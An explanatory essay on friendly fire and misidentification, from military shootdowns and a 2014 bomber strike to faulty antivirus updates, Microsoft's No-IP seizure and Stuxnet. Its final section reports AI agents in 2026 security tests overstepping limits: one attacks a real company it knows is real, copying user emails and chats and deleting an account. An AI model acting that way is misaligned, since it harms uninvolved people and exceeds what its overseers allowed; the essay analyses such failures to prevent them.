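Besides the strobes, there was another clue on the pod's screen, which still showed the group's last reported position, about 140 metres from the target. The crew had drawn a circle with a radius of 140 metres around it to allow for bomb fragments. But in his formal strike request at 20:01, the controller said the nearest friendly troops were 300 metres west of the target, which he later called a mistake. Nobody questioned why the reported friendly position had moved to the other side of the ridge.

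A strike within 300 metres of friendly troops counted as "danger close", and the ground commander had to authorise it by giving his initials. The crew discussed this among themselves but not with the controller, and nobody declared the strike danger close.

Six minutes after the request, a crew member asked the controller to confirm the 300 metres. The controller replied that all the friendly troops were there with their strobes on, and urged the crew to attack. The investigators inferred that the crew member had sensed something was wrong with the distances. But the controller could answer his question by simply repeating the figure. It would have been more useful to ask why the figure differed from the position on the screen.

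Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the people involved in this strike had time to check their target. The bomber needed four passes and about 20 minutes to drop its bombs because the crew entered data incorrectly and radio contact kept failing. They spent the delay working on the weapons and the radio, and the controller did not recheck where the friendly troops were. Meanwhile, McDonald took the strobe off his helmet, fixed it to a pack to mark the low ground as friendly, and climbed the ridge to join his men. Central Command could not determine whether the troops were still under effective fire when the bombs fell.

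The bombs killed McDonald, Studenmund, three other American soldiers and an Afghan sergeant. One bomb landed on the requested coordinates. The other landed eight metres away because the crew had entered a slightly different position. The crew had passed that position back to the controller before the strike, and he did not notice the difference.

### The dispute over blame

The investigation, led by Major General Jeffrey Harrigian of the Air Force, concluded that standard procedures and effective communication would have prevented the deaths. It found that the ground commander had the right to approve a strike in self-defence and reasonably believed that his troops were under attack. But the identification of the ridge as an enemy position fell short of "reasonable certainty", because it rested mainly on the bomber's pod. The controller had been watching video from the same pod, so his agreement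 with the crew did not independently confirm the target.

Others disagreed about who was responsible. In October, The Washington Times (2014) cited defence experts who mainly blamed the choice of a strategic bomber, whose wide orbit kept the strobes out of range of the pilot's goggles. In December, it reported that Lieutenant General Charles Cleveland, head of Army Special Operations Command, had cleared the team's commander and another Special Forces soldier of wrongdoing, which the newspaper considered a rejection of Central Command's findings about them. A later *60 Minutes* report again raised the question of whether the equipment was really to blame, according to *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018).

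The criticism of the bomber is partly justified, because flying closer might have brought the strobes within range of the goggles. Flying lower on the same orbit would not have been enough, because the orbit's distance of five miles (about 8,000 metres) was already beyond that range. The crew had asked to fly lower, but the controller had refused because a drone was using that airspace.

It seems unfair to blame individuals for not knowing the pod's limits when the manuals didn't mention them and so many of their colleagues made the same mistake. The mistake about the friendly position is harder to excuse, because the people involved didn't need to know anything about infrared to see that the target was 140 metres from a position they had marked as friendly.

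## Aircraft lost to their own side, 2024 to 2026

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F fighter that was about to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A Refueling Mission* pointed out that the Gettysburg belonged to the same class as the Vincennes but had a far more advanced Aegis system and better data links. The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025 with many passages blacked out, but the public evidence is still much better than for the four or more American fighters lost in apparent friendly fire during the 2026 war with Iran.

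### A night of real attacks

The carrier Truman led a strike group that included its escort ships and aircraft. The group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier to fight the Houthis, Iranian-backed rebels in Yemen who were attacking merchant ships. According to the Indian think tank CAPSS, the Gettysburg was the group's air defence commander, so its crew had to protect the other ships as well as their own.

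On the evening of 21 December the group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets. The Houthis responded earlier than the cruiser's crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. US Central Command said at the time that American ships and aircraft had shot down several drones and one such missile before the accident (Fortune, 2024). The group spent several hours defending itself, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea region*. The crew therefore had good reason to expect more missiles.

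The Houthi response also disrupted the plan for friendly aircraft, because commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with concerns, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg took no part in planning the strikes, and that people in its control room did not understand when the jets were to leave or how they were to return.

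As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. Two were still in the air. The ship's screens showed them as "unknown", and the crew thought they were anti-ship cruise missiles. Like the F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994, the crew were trying to identify aircraft they believed could not be friendly.

### What the crew could not see

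Nearly every system that might have shown the jets were friendly had a fault or a gap in coverage. The table combines details from Air Force Times, The Aviationist and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

| System | What it normally provides | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Replies from friendly transponders | Old replies left on the screen, missing Mode 5 replies |
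| Cooperative Engagement Capability | Tracks built from several ships' and aircraft's radar data | IFF replies not matched to these tracks |
| Link 16 | A data link on which friendly aircraft report their own position and identity | Down for about three hours that evening, and unreliable for weeks before |
| The cruiser's SPY-1 radar | The ship's own view of the air | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
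| E-2D Hawkeye radar plane | A view from above, beyond the ship's horizon | Radar malfunction |

Link 16 had come back online more than two hours before the shootdown, but investigators still listed a fault in how it reported the positions of friendly aircraft.

The crew at the consoles had just taken over from the previous shift, and nobody had told them that IFF was failing, according to The Washington Times (2025). This made the missing replies much more misleading. If a working IFF system gets a reply from 98 percent of friendly aircraft, silence is 50 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. If the system is down half the time, it gets replies from only 49 percent of friends, and silence is only about twice as likely from an enemy. An operator who doesn't know about the fault will treat silence as much stronger evidence of an enemy than it is.

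A warning at the start of the shift might not have been enough. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025) repeats an account of the investigation that gives an average of 11 breakdowns a day in the ship's identification systems, or about one every two hours. WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable accidents* (2025) reports that some of the crew had been on duty for more than nine hours. With breakdowns that frequent, operators needed their screens to show continuously whether IFF was working.

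More senior people had known about the problems for months. CAPSS reports that the Gettysburg deployed with known faults in IFF, Link 16 and the system for combining radar data. Early in the deployment, the Navy had noted "significant degradation" in the ship's ability to exchange data, according to Business Insider. Yet the strike group left the IFF failures largely unaddressed.

### Two missiles, 92 seconds apart

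The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft. Its crew saw the Gettysburg launch a missile and assumed the target was a Houthi drone they had also been looking for. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit.

Ninety-two seconds after the first shot, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18F, according to WHRO. This jet had recently refueled from the first and was also coming in to land. Its crew saw the first missile explode and the second one launch. The pilot switched on the afterburners to try to outrun it, and the crew sent several mayday calls. They were about to eject when they saw the missile's motor burn out. It passed one or two plane lengths behind them, close enough to shake the aircraft, and exploded in the water.

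Sources differ on why the missile missed the second jet. The news agency AP reported that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, and The Washington Times wrote that it deactivated. The aircrew's account mentions only the motor burning out and the missile flying past. Both versions could be true, since a disabled missile can keep flying. If AP is right, somebody on the Gettysburg recognised the error in time to save the jet.

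Several people raised doubts, but the known warnings came around the time of the first launch or later. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the minute in which the firing began, the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on what the group had labelled a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have ordered a halt, did not do so for almost five minutes.

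The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third friendly jet. WHRO reports that someone aboard yelled "abort" before the crew could fire at it. The public accounts do not identify this person or explain what they had noticed. TWZ reports that other calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard.

The investigators concluded that people on watch across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. Ninety-two seconds is long enough to give an order over the radio, but only if the warning reaches the right person almost immediately. A standing rule to stop all firing after any report of friendly fire, until someone checks it, would have needed less coordination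 but would have been risky during a missile attack.

### Training, cohesion and faulty equipment

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three causes: too little training together, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and if necessary stepping in, when a colleague is making a mistake.

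The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut an earlier exercise for the whole group from ten days to two. A strike group official told investigators that the group had simply moved down a list of tasks and never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. Training that gave them that chance might have revealed that the cruiser's picture of friendly aircraft did not match the carrier's.

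The findings about backup resemble those on the Vincennes and Patriot crews. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG deployment* reports that people throughout the chain of command missed warning signs, failed to voice concerns and relied too much on the ship's technology. But they relied on it partly because they didn't know it was faulty. A sailor who expects the system to show friendly aircraft as friendly has no obvious reason to challenge a captain who treats an unknown aircraft as a threat.

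Investigators put most of the blame on the captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him regain an understanding of the situation. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him in January 2025, while The Washington Times says he left at the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not published any punishments. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's combined risk from poor equipment and limited proficiency.

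The official summary does not mention equipment, and The Aviationist states that no mechanical failure contributed. That statement is hard to reconcile with the faults the same article describes, or with what Navy officials told reporters. They said the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. Neither figure measures how much more reliably crews can now identify aircraft.

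The equipment and the crew probably caused different parts of the error. Faulty IFF and data links can explain why the jets appeared as unknowns, but not why the crew took them for cruise missiles. The crew based that conclusion on what they expected. A working IFF system could have protected the jets even if the crew was badly briefed, and a well-briefed crew would have known that friendly jets were still landing.

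### Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. *Why Modern Militaries Still Struggle with Friendly Fire* (Abraham, 2026) reports that Central Command called it an apparent case of friendly fire involving Kuwaiti air defences. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that an Iranian surface-to-air missile shot down one of the same pilots over Iran about a month later.

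Later data support the initial description. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, lists all three jets as lost to friendly fire. But the list does not show why the Kuwaitis fired, whether they queried the jets by IFF, or what they thought they were shooting at.

The three errors almost certainly shared a cause. If each jet had independently faced a one-in-a-thousand risk of misidentification, the chance of losing all three would have been one in a billion. An IFF mismatch may have affected the whole group of aircraft, or the defenders may have believed that no American jets were in the area. The public evidence does not favour either explanation.

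### The Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

An American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026, and rescuers recovered the pilot in good condition. Two days later Central Command said its preliminary assessment attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The statement also described several Iranian drone and missile threats to merchant ships and American forces beforehand (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The full investigation is still open.

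CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) treated this as confirmation of friendly fire. An unnamed official told AP that American forces had fired on the jet, but Slayton notes that it was unclear whether anything hit it. The pilot may therefore have ejected from an undamaged aircraft to escape a missile, as the first crew did over the Red Sea. It is also unclear what type of aircraft attacked the F-16 and what its crew believed about the jet. The earlier drone and missile threats make misidentification plausible but do not prove it.

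Abdalla (2026) reported in *Pentagon drops 'friendly fire' term after US fighter jet mistakenly shot down* that the Pentagon has since announced it will use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The new term is less informative because it could also describe an attack on a civilian vehicle. Nor does it indicate whether the crew misidentified the F-16 or correctly identified a real threat but sent the weapon to the wrong place.

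### The opposite error at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 an enemy drone hit Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and wounding dozens. The drone came in low, and nobody tried to shoot it down. The next day two unnamed officials said that the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning to the base at the same time (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*).

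If that account is right, this was a missed hostile. But the account was a preliminary explanation from people who were not authorised to speak, so it deserves much less confidence than the findings on the Gettysburg. The defenders may instead have failed to detect the drone because it flew so low, in which case they never had a chance to identify it and better IFF would not have helped. No one tried to shoot it down, which is consistent with both explanations.

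The possible mix-up is still useful for comparing the harm from the two errors. Firing on the returning American drone would have destroyed a machine, whereas letting the enemy drone through killed three people. A base should therefore be more willing to fire on an uncertain drone than on an uncertain crewed aircraft. But the defenders first have to know that the object is a drone, and if they shot at every drone that came back, they would soon have none of their own. An agreed time and route for returning drones would provide another check.

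### What drones and coalitions change

Drones and cruise missiles leave less time for identification, partly because many of them fly low. A ship's radar cannot detect low-flying objects far beyond the horizon. If its antenna is *h*₁ metres above the sea and a missile is flying at *h*₂ metres, the radar can detect the missile at up to about 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres. With the antenna at 15 metres and the missile at 10, that is 29 kilometres, which a missile travelling at 270 metres a second would cover in 107 seconds. A radar plane can detect the missile much earlier, so the Hawkeye's malfunction over the Red Sea may have left the crew with less time to identify targets, as well as less information.

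Drones also increase the number of tracks, both hostile and friendly. Speed and height are little help in telling one side's slow drones from the other's. A drone has no crew on board to notice a missile and call for help. Its operator may be far away and unaware that a ship near the drone is about to fire.

Coalitions add another problem, which is that allies' systems may not work together. In February 2024, for example, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. According to Business Insider, the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, not because anyone corrected the identification.

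Allies without compatible equipment or current codes cannot answer an encrypted IFF query. Commanders can compensate by sharing flight plans, connecting data links or using an unencrypted mode, but they have to arrange this before combat begins and test it with the people who will rely on it. In the Gettysburg case, even two ships of the same navy may not have had enough practice together.

Software that recognises targets from their appearance could help identify friends who cannot answer a query, but it may mistake them for enemies if they use similar equipment. *Algorithmic Fratricide*, a 2025 opinion article in Small Wars Journal, imagines an AI system that has learned to associate the Soviet-designed T-72 tank with enemies. The system labels a coalition partner's T-72 hostile with 89 percent confidence, a figure that reflects its training examples rather than who owns the tank. The article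 recommends testing such systems on allied and captured equipment, with faulty sensors and out-of-date information, before anyone uses them in combat.

It also warns that one model's mistake could spread to every unit running it, whereas it says the 2003 failure was in a single Patriot battery. This contrast is too strong, because two Patriot batteries and their command post all mistook the same F/A-18 for a missile. But the concern about shared software is sound, and a partner using a different system may provide a better check than several units running the same model.

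## Security software that hit the wrong machines

Ordinary security software was repeating individual mistakes across many computers long before AI agents attacked the wrong organisations in 2026. By 2009, researchers were comparing its errors to fratricide.

### Cyber friendly fire

Greitzer and colleagues wrote their 2009 report on cyber friendly fire at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab. They define the term to include defensive actions as well as attacks, but not sabotage by insiders or accidents unrelated to an attack.

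Counting defensive actions as friendly fire was controversial. At a workshop in February 2009, an Air Force researcher gave the example of a coating that hides aircraft from radar but makes some of them crash, which would be an engineering failure rather than friendly fire. Greitzer and colleagues countered with a case in which a pilot releases flares to divert a missile and another friendly aircraft sucks them into its engine. They count this as friendly fire because the pilot was actively responding to an attack.

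The laboratory's own network provided two examples. Its staff evaluated a tool that would automatically switch off the network port that malicious traffic came from. If the tool could not control the nearest switch, it moved up to the next one and cut off every device connected through it, which in one instance would have disconnected an entire building. Another time, the laboratory detected a huge number of break-in attempts from a state university and blocked all the university's traffic, then learned that it had interrupted a joint research project. In both cases the source was identified correctly but the response was too broad, so cyber friendly fire can happen without misidentification.

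Three of the report's five causes come from research on fratricide: poor awareness of the situation, inadequate training, and stress. The other two, attribution and automation, are particularly important in software. Attribution is difficult because attackers often work through hijacked computers, so a counterattack on the apparent source may hit another victim. Automation is needed because people are too slow to deal with every attack by hand, but an automatic response also acts on false alarms.

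Greitzer and colleagues proposed studying how much to automate, how to measure whether a defensive tool deserves trust, and how to predict what else an action will break. They also wanted administrators to practise on realistic copies of their own networks. In the meantime, they thought it reasonable to automate firewall changes, because an organisation could repair any damage itself, but inappropriate to automate counterattacks. The report relies on anecdotes, so it doesn't show how common such errors were. Its distinction between firewall changes and counterattacks also assumes that an organisation can still make repairs after a mistake, and five months later many of McAfee's customers found that they could not do so easily.

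### A virus definition that matched Windows

Antivirus programs recognise malicious files by comparing them with definitions, which are patterns found in known viruses. At 9 a.m. Eastern time on 21 April 2010, the security company McAfee released a faulty set of definitions. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, one definition matched svchost.exe, a core Windows file that runs background services, including networking. McAfee's program misidentified the file as the Wecorl virus and quarantined it. The computers lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly.

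The update identified malicious files only by their resemblance to a pattern. A McAfee spokesperson quoted by eWeek said it was meant to catch a threat that attacked critical Windows files, so the definition had to distinguish infected system files from healthy ones. The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) noted that antivirus companies were already making more use of whitelists (lists of known good files) to prevent such errors. A whitelist match would have been positive evidence that a file was friendly, much like a valid IFF reply. The Register could not tell whether McAfee had failed to use a whitelist or had used one that did not work.

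McAfee had also not tested the definitions on the combination of Windows and antivirus software that failed. It admitted this to customers in a document described in Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*. *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), a blog post by an IT worker who heard a McAfee engineer explain the error, gives a possible reason. An employee had reportedly changed the test environment to match a government defence customer's computers, and nobody changed it back. This account is second-hand, but it fits McAfee's public admission.

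McAfee said the error affected less than 1 percent of its business customers. It did not know how many computers that meant, and Fox News reported estimates, based on online posts, ranging from thousands to possibly hundreds of thousands. Although the overall percentage was small, a large share of the computers at some organisations failed. At the University of Michigan's health system and medical school, 8,000 of 25,000 computers failed, and a hospital in Syracuse, New York, lost 2,500 of 6,000, according to local reports cited by The Independent. About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and turned away emergency patients who did not have traumatic injuries.

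McAfee soon withdrew the update and issued a corrected one, but this did not repair the computers that had already failed. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, explained that the tool many companies used to distribute definitions had probably spread the faulty ones faster, and that it could not undo the damage because the affected computers were offline. In many offices, technicians had to visit each computer, start it in a restricted mode and copy files onto it by hand. A few administrators repaired computers remotely where the Windows file was still in place.

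Quarantine should be easy to reverse because it only moves a file. In this case, moving the file also disabled the network needed to send the correction. Reversing an action therefore requires both a step that undoes it and systems that still work well enough to carry out that step.

### Microsoft's seizure of the No-IP domains

The McAfee program misidentified a file on McAfee customers' computers. Four years later, Microsoft acted against criminals who were using another company's service, and most of the people it harmed were not on its list of suspects.

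The company, Vitalwerks, runs No-IP, a dynamic DNS service. The numerical address of a home internet connection often changes, so No-IP gives each customer a fixed name, called a hostname, and keeps it pointed at the current address. Many people use this to reach a security camera or home computer remotely. Criminals were also using it to stay in contact with computers they had infected with two families of malicious software, Bladabindi and Jenxcus.

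*Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption* (Boscovich, 2014) reports that Microsoft had detected these programs more than 7.4 million times in a year. Microsoft's research found that, among dynamic DNS providers, criminals used No-IP for 93 percent of these infections. On 26 June 2014 a federal court in Nevada gave Microsoft control of 23 No-IP domains, each of which contained many customers' hostnames. *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* (Ullrich, 2014) notes that the order allowed Microsoft to block only the malicious hostnames, so it had to let everyone else's traffic through.

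When Microsoft took over on 30 June, its servers failed to answer queries for millions of legitimate hostnames. Microsoft and No-IP described the scale differently. Microsoft's figures below come from Boscovich, Krebs on Security (2014) and Benton's *Microsoft admits to technical error in IP takeover, but No-IP still down*. No-IP's figures come from Krebs on Security and the company's own *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014).

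| | Microsoft | No-IP |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hostnames | More than 18,400 | Little more than 2,000 of those still active |
| Legitimate users cut off | "A number of" customers | 1.8 million customers, with nearly 5 million hostnames |
| Service restored | 6 a.m. Pacific time on 1 July | Within 24 hours of the domains' return on 2 and 3 July |

No-IP had an interest in emphasising the damage, but Microsoft admitted a "technical error" and does not seem to have published its own total. By No-IP's figures, about one hostname in 2,500 was an active target. Lemos (2014) reports in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* that the last users came back online after nearly a week.

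Microsoft treated a hostname as malicious because it was on the company's list. According to No-IP, most of that list was out of date because its staff had already banned many of the accounts. But errors in the list cannot explain the millions of other failures. Microsoft had not adequately checked whether its servers could do the filtering it had promised the court. No-IP said the servers were misconfigured and could not handle the billions of queries it usually received each day.

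EFF, a digital rights group, called the seizure order 99.6 percent overbroad. The order told Microsoft to leave legitimate traffic alone, so that figure describes what happened rather than what the court authorised. EFF had a stronger objection to the procedure, because the judge heard only from Microsoft. Microsoft said it aimed to let through traffic to other hostnames, "if there are any such sub-domains at all". No-IP could have told the court that there were millions, and how much traffic they received.

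Microsoft argued for secrecy on the grounds that the criminals would have moved to another provider if they had known about the case. EFF replied that this was a reason to keep it from the criminals, but not from No-IP. The disagreement depended on whether No-IP was trustworthy. Microsoft said No-IP had failed to act on repeated reports of abuse from security researchers, while Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, told Krebs on Security that the company had always been very responsive. In the settlement on 9 July, Microsoft accepted that No-IP was "not knowingly involved". This weakens the case for treating No-IP as an adversary, though it does not show that the company had policed its service well.

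The operation did hurt its intended targets. Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Seizure Of No-IP Domains Disrupted Criminals & Innocents Alike* reports that researchers at the security company Kaspersky estimated it had disrupted about a quarter of the advanced hacking groups they monitored. Asking No-IP to remove the malicious hostnames might have achieved less, since the criminals could have registered new ones. But the benefit came from blocking those hostnames, which did not require cutting off the legitimate ones.

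Returning the domains restored the service but did not undo all the harm to its users. In a No-IP press release (2014), one customer said he could not check on his elderly father through the family's security cameras. A student's newly published app stopped working and drew bad reviews, which remained after the connection came back.

### A selective weapon that spread widely

Stuxnet was a sabotage program that security researchers discovered in June 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it interfered with the machinery that controlled the centrifuges. It spread between Windows computers through local networks and on USB sticks, which could carry it into places with no internet connection.

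Stuxnet interfered with machinery only if the industrial equipment matched a particular configuration. This resembles a "weapons tight" order, which requires a target to be positively identified before any attack. Stuxnet's test for spreading was much looser, and it copied itself onto computers without establishing that they had anything to do with the plant. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran.

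The configuration was good evidence of identity because few plants would have had the same equipment arranged in the same way, but the program never checked who owned the plant. An unrelated plant with a matching configuration would have passed the test, just as French-built aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War could have belonged to either side. No such case has been publicly confirmed, so the check seems to have worked, although this may be largely because the equipment was rare.

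The owners of the other infected computers still had to find and remove Stuxnet. Antivirus companies released tools for this, and Microsoft fixed the Windows flaws that Stuxnet had used. Stuxnet's code also included a date in June 2012 after which it would stop spreading. These measures could not repair broken centrifuges. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of them, though they could not be sure Stuxnet had broken them all.

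Stuxnet acted against the wrong target whenever it broke into a stranger's computer, even if it did nothing else there. It looks extremely precise when judged only by its payload, but a check just before the most destructive step does not protect the people affected by earlier steps.

### One error on many machines

A wrong software rule can act on every matching machine within hours, whereas a crew that misidentifies an aircraft usually endangers only that aircraft and perhaps a few others nearby. Suppose an antivirus company protects 100,000 computers, and each has a separate 1 percent chance of failing after an update. About 1,000 will fail every time. If instead each update has a 1 percent chance of disabling every computer, the average is still 1,000, but most updates cause no failures and about one in 100 disables all 100,000 computers. Simultaneous failure is much harder to recover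 from, because no working computers are left to take over and there are too few technicians to repair them all.

Limiting what each copy of a program may touch does not solve this. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes a NATO research group's design for software that would defend military computers with little human help. The software could delete or quarantine other software only on the computer where it was installed, and only as its rules of engagement allowed. Kott and colleagues acknowledged that it might still "break" a friendly computer, and thought commanders should weigh that risk against the harm an enemy could do. McAfee's program also acted only on the computers where it was installed, but it was installed on a great many.

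With software, unlike weapons, people can often try an action on a few machines before repeating it on the rest. A commenter at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security problems, said their organisation had avoided the McAfee failure by giving new definitions to a small pilot group first and then to larger groups in turn.

A pilot group can be small. If an update disables 5 percent of an organisation's computers, a random group of *n* computers has about a 0.95ⁿ chance of including none of the affected ones. A group of 60 would therefore reveal the fault more than 95 percent of the time. But the group has to include the kinds of computer that the organisation uses. McAfee's tests left out the combination that failed, so running them on more computers without that combination would not have helped.

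Staging also leaves the remaining computers without protection against new viruses while they wait. The McAfee engineer's advice included delaying updates so that other customers would discover any faults first, but this fails if everyone waits. In the No-IP case, a trial on one of the 23 domains might have exposed the server problem while affecting fewer people. It might also have warned the criminals, who could then have moved their hostnames before Microsoft took over the rest.

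## The AI agent that attacked a real company with its target's name

An AI agent chooses its targets as it goes along, whereas an antivirus program applies the same rule to every computer. In a 2026 security test, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 model was assigned to break into a fictional company. It broke into a real company with a nearly identical name, and so did the agents in three other runs of the same test. The agent noticed that the company was real but assumed, without checking, that it had permission to attack.

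Anthropic gave the first public account in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. Its longer September report describes experiments on the model and revises some of the July conclusions.

### An exercise connected to the internet

The exercise came from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data. The flag was the name of a user on the fictional company's chat application.

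Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company noticed until July. Irregular sometimes deliberately gives models controlled internet access because real attackers have it, so the two companies needed to agree on the setting for each exercise.

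Anthropic and Irregular also describe the instructions differently. Anthropic says the prompt did not state which systems were in scope or limit where the model could look for the flag. Irregular says the instructions included the target's name and its addresses on the internal network. Both accounts can be true, because giving an agent an address to start from does not forbid it to go elsewhere. The internal addresses would have excluded a public website under the usual rule that anything not listed is off limits, but nobody had told the model to apply that rule.

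Anthropic had also left off the safeguards its released products use to block hacking, since the test was meant to measure what the model could do. Apart from the model's own safety training, only the network settings protected outsiders. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

Irregular usually checks that an invented company name does not belong to a real company or website. It says it missed this one through human oversight, that the real domain was not widely known, and that new domains can appear after it has designed an exercise. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that these are three different causes and that Irregular does not say which one applied. The cause matters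 because Irregular's proposed fix, rechecking names before each run, would catch a newly registered domain but could miss an obscure old one again unless the check itself improves.

### What happened to the company's data

Anthropic studied one of the four runs most closely because it contained the most aggressive actions. The agent made about 1,800 tool calls against the assigned target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found the real company's web application. At tool call 1820, it remarked that the website was real and reachable.

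Over about the next 100 actions, the agent downloaded the email addresses of all the application's users, read their records, copied chat histories and deleted a user account. It counted 433 users and described them as real. The attack ended only because the company's system stopped responding. About 100 actions later, the agent was still trying to work out which of the users the organisers had added as the flag.

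Across the four runs, the agents also extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In July Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found. The attacked company may be able to restore a deleted account from a backup, but nobody can undo the copying of private messages.

The agent found user accounts with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind in earlier attacks. An agent looking for signs of a capture-the-flag exercise could easily take such an account as proof that the organisers had set up the site. If Anthropic is right, earlier mistaken attacks were leaving evidence that could mislead later agents, much as Patriot radars may have caused one another's false missile tracks in 2003.

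### How common the mistake was

Anthropic found the attacks by checking its own records. On 21 July its competitor OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. Two days later Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its test runs, and within a day it had found three incidents that affected three organisations. It contacted two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported. A tester therefore cannot count on the victim to report an attack on the wrong target.

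The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. Irregular reports that fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations were affected, usually after hundreds of steps. If each run has a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking an uninvolved party, the chance of at least one such attack in 10,000 independent runs is 63 percent.

The overall rate is also weak evidence of how an agent behaves once it has failed at its task and found a plausible substitute. Judging that would require knowing how many agents reached the real company's website and left without attacking it, and neither company has published that number. The Record criticised Irregular for not giving even the total number of incidents.

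Other developers' models made the same mistake. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website because the site's domain matched a fictional target's name, and Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the same domain. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks such incidents, quotes a report that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. According to Google, Gemini ended each intrusion when it determined that the company was real. Google's account should be read with some caution because it concerns its own model, but it suggests that an agent in this position can stop when it recognizes that a company is real.

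### Why the name and the connection proved nothing

Opus 4.7 gave two reasons for treating the company as part of the exercise. The website was reachable from the exercise network, and it had the target's name.

In a sealed network, being able to reach a machine is excellent evidence that it belongs to the exercise, because the organisers must have put every machine there. On the open internet, an agent can also reach almost everyone else's machines. It is about as likely to be able to connect to a stranger's site as to one in the exercise, so connecting should not change its estimate of whether the site belongs to the exercise. An agent that counts the connection as evidence makes the same kind of mistake as the bomber crew over Afghanistan in 2014, who counted the missing strobes as evidence.

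The agent had enough information to notice the problem, because its prompt said it had no internet access and it had just recognised a real website. The prompt may have been wrong about the network, in which case the organisers had not chosen what the agent could reach. The agent instead favoured the explanation that the organisers had made an arrangement with a real company, which was possible but not mentioned in the prompt.

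The matching name was weak evidence because the agent had found the site by looking for the fictional company's name, so whatever it found was likely to have that name or a similar one. A match would have been stronger evidence if the agent had reached the site another way, such as through a link from the assigned target, and only then noticed the name. Invented company names also have to sound plausible, which makes it more likely that a real company uses them.

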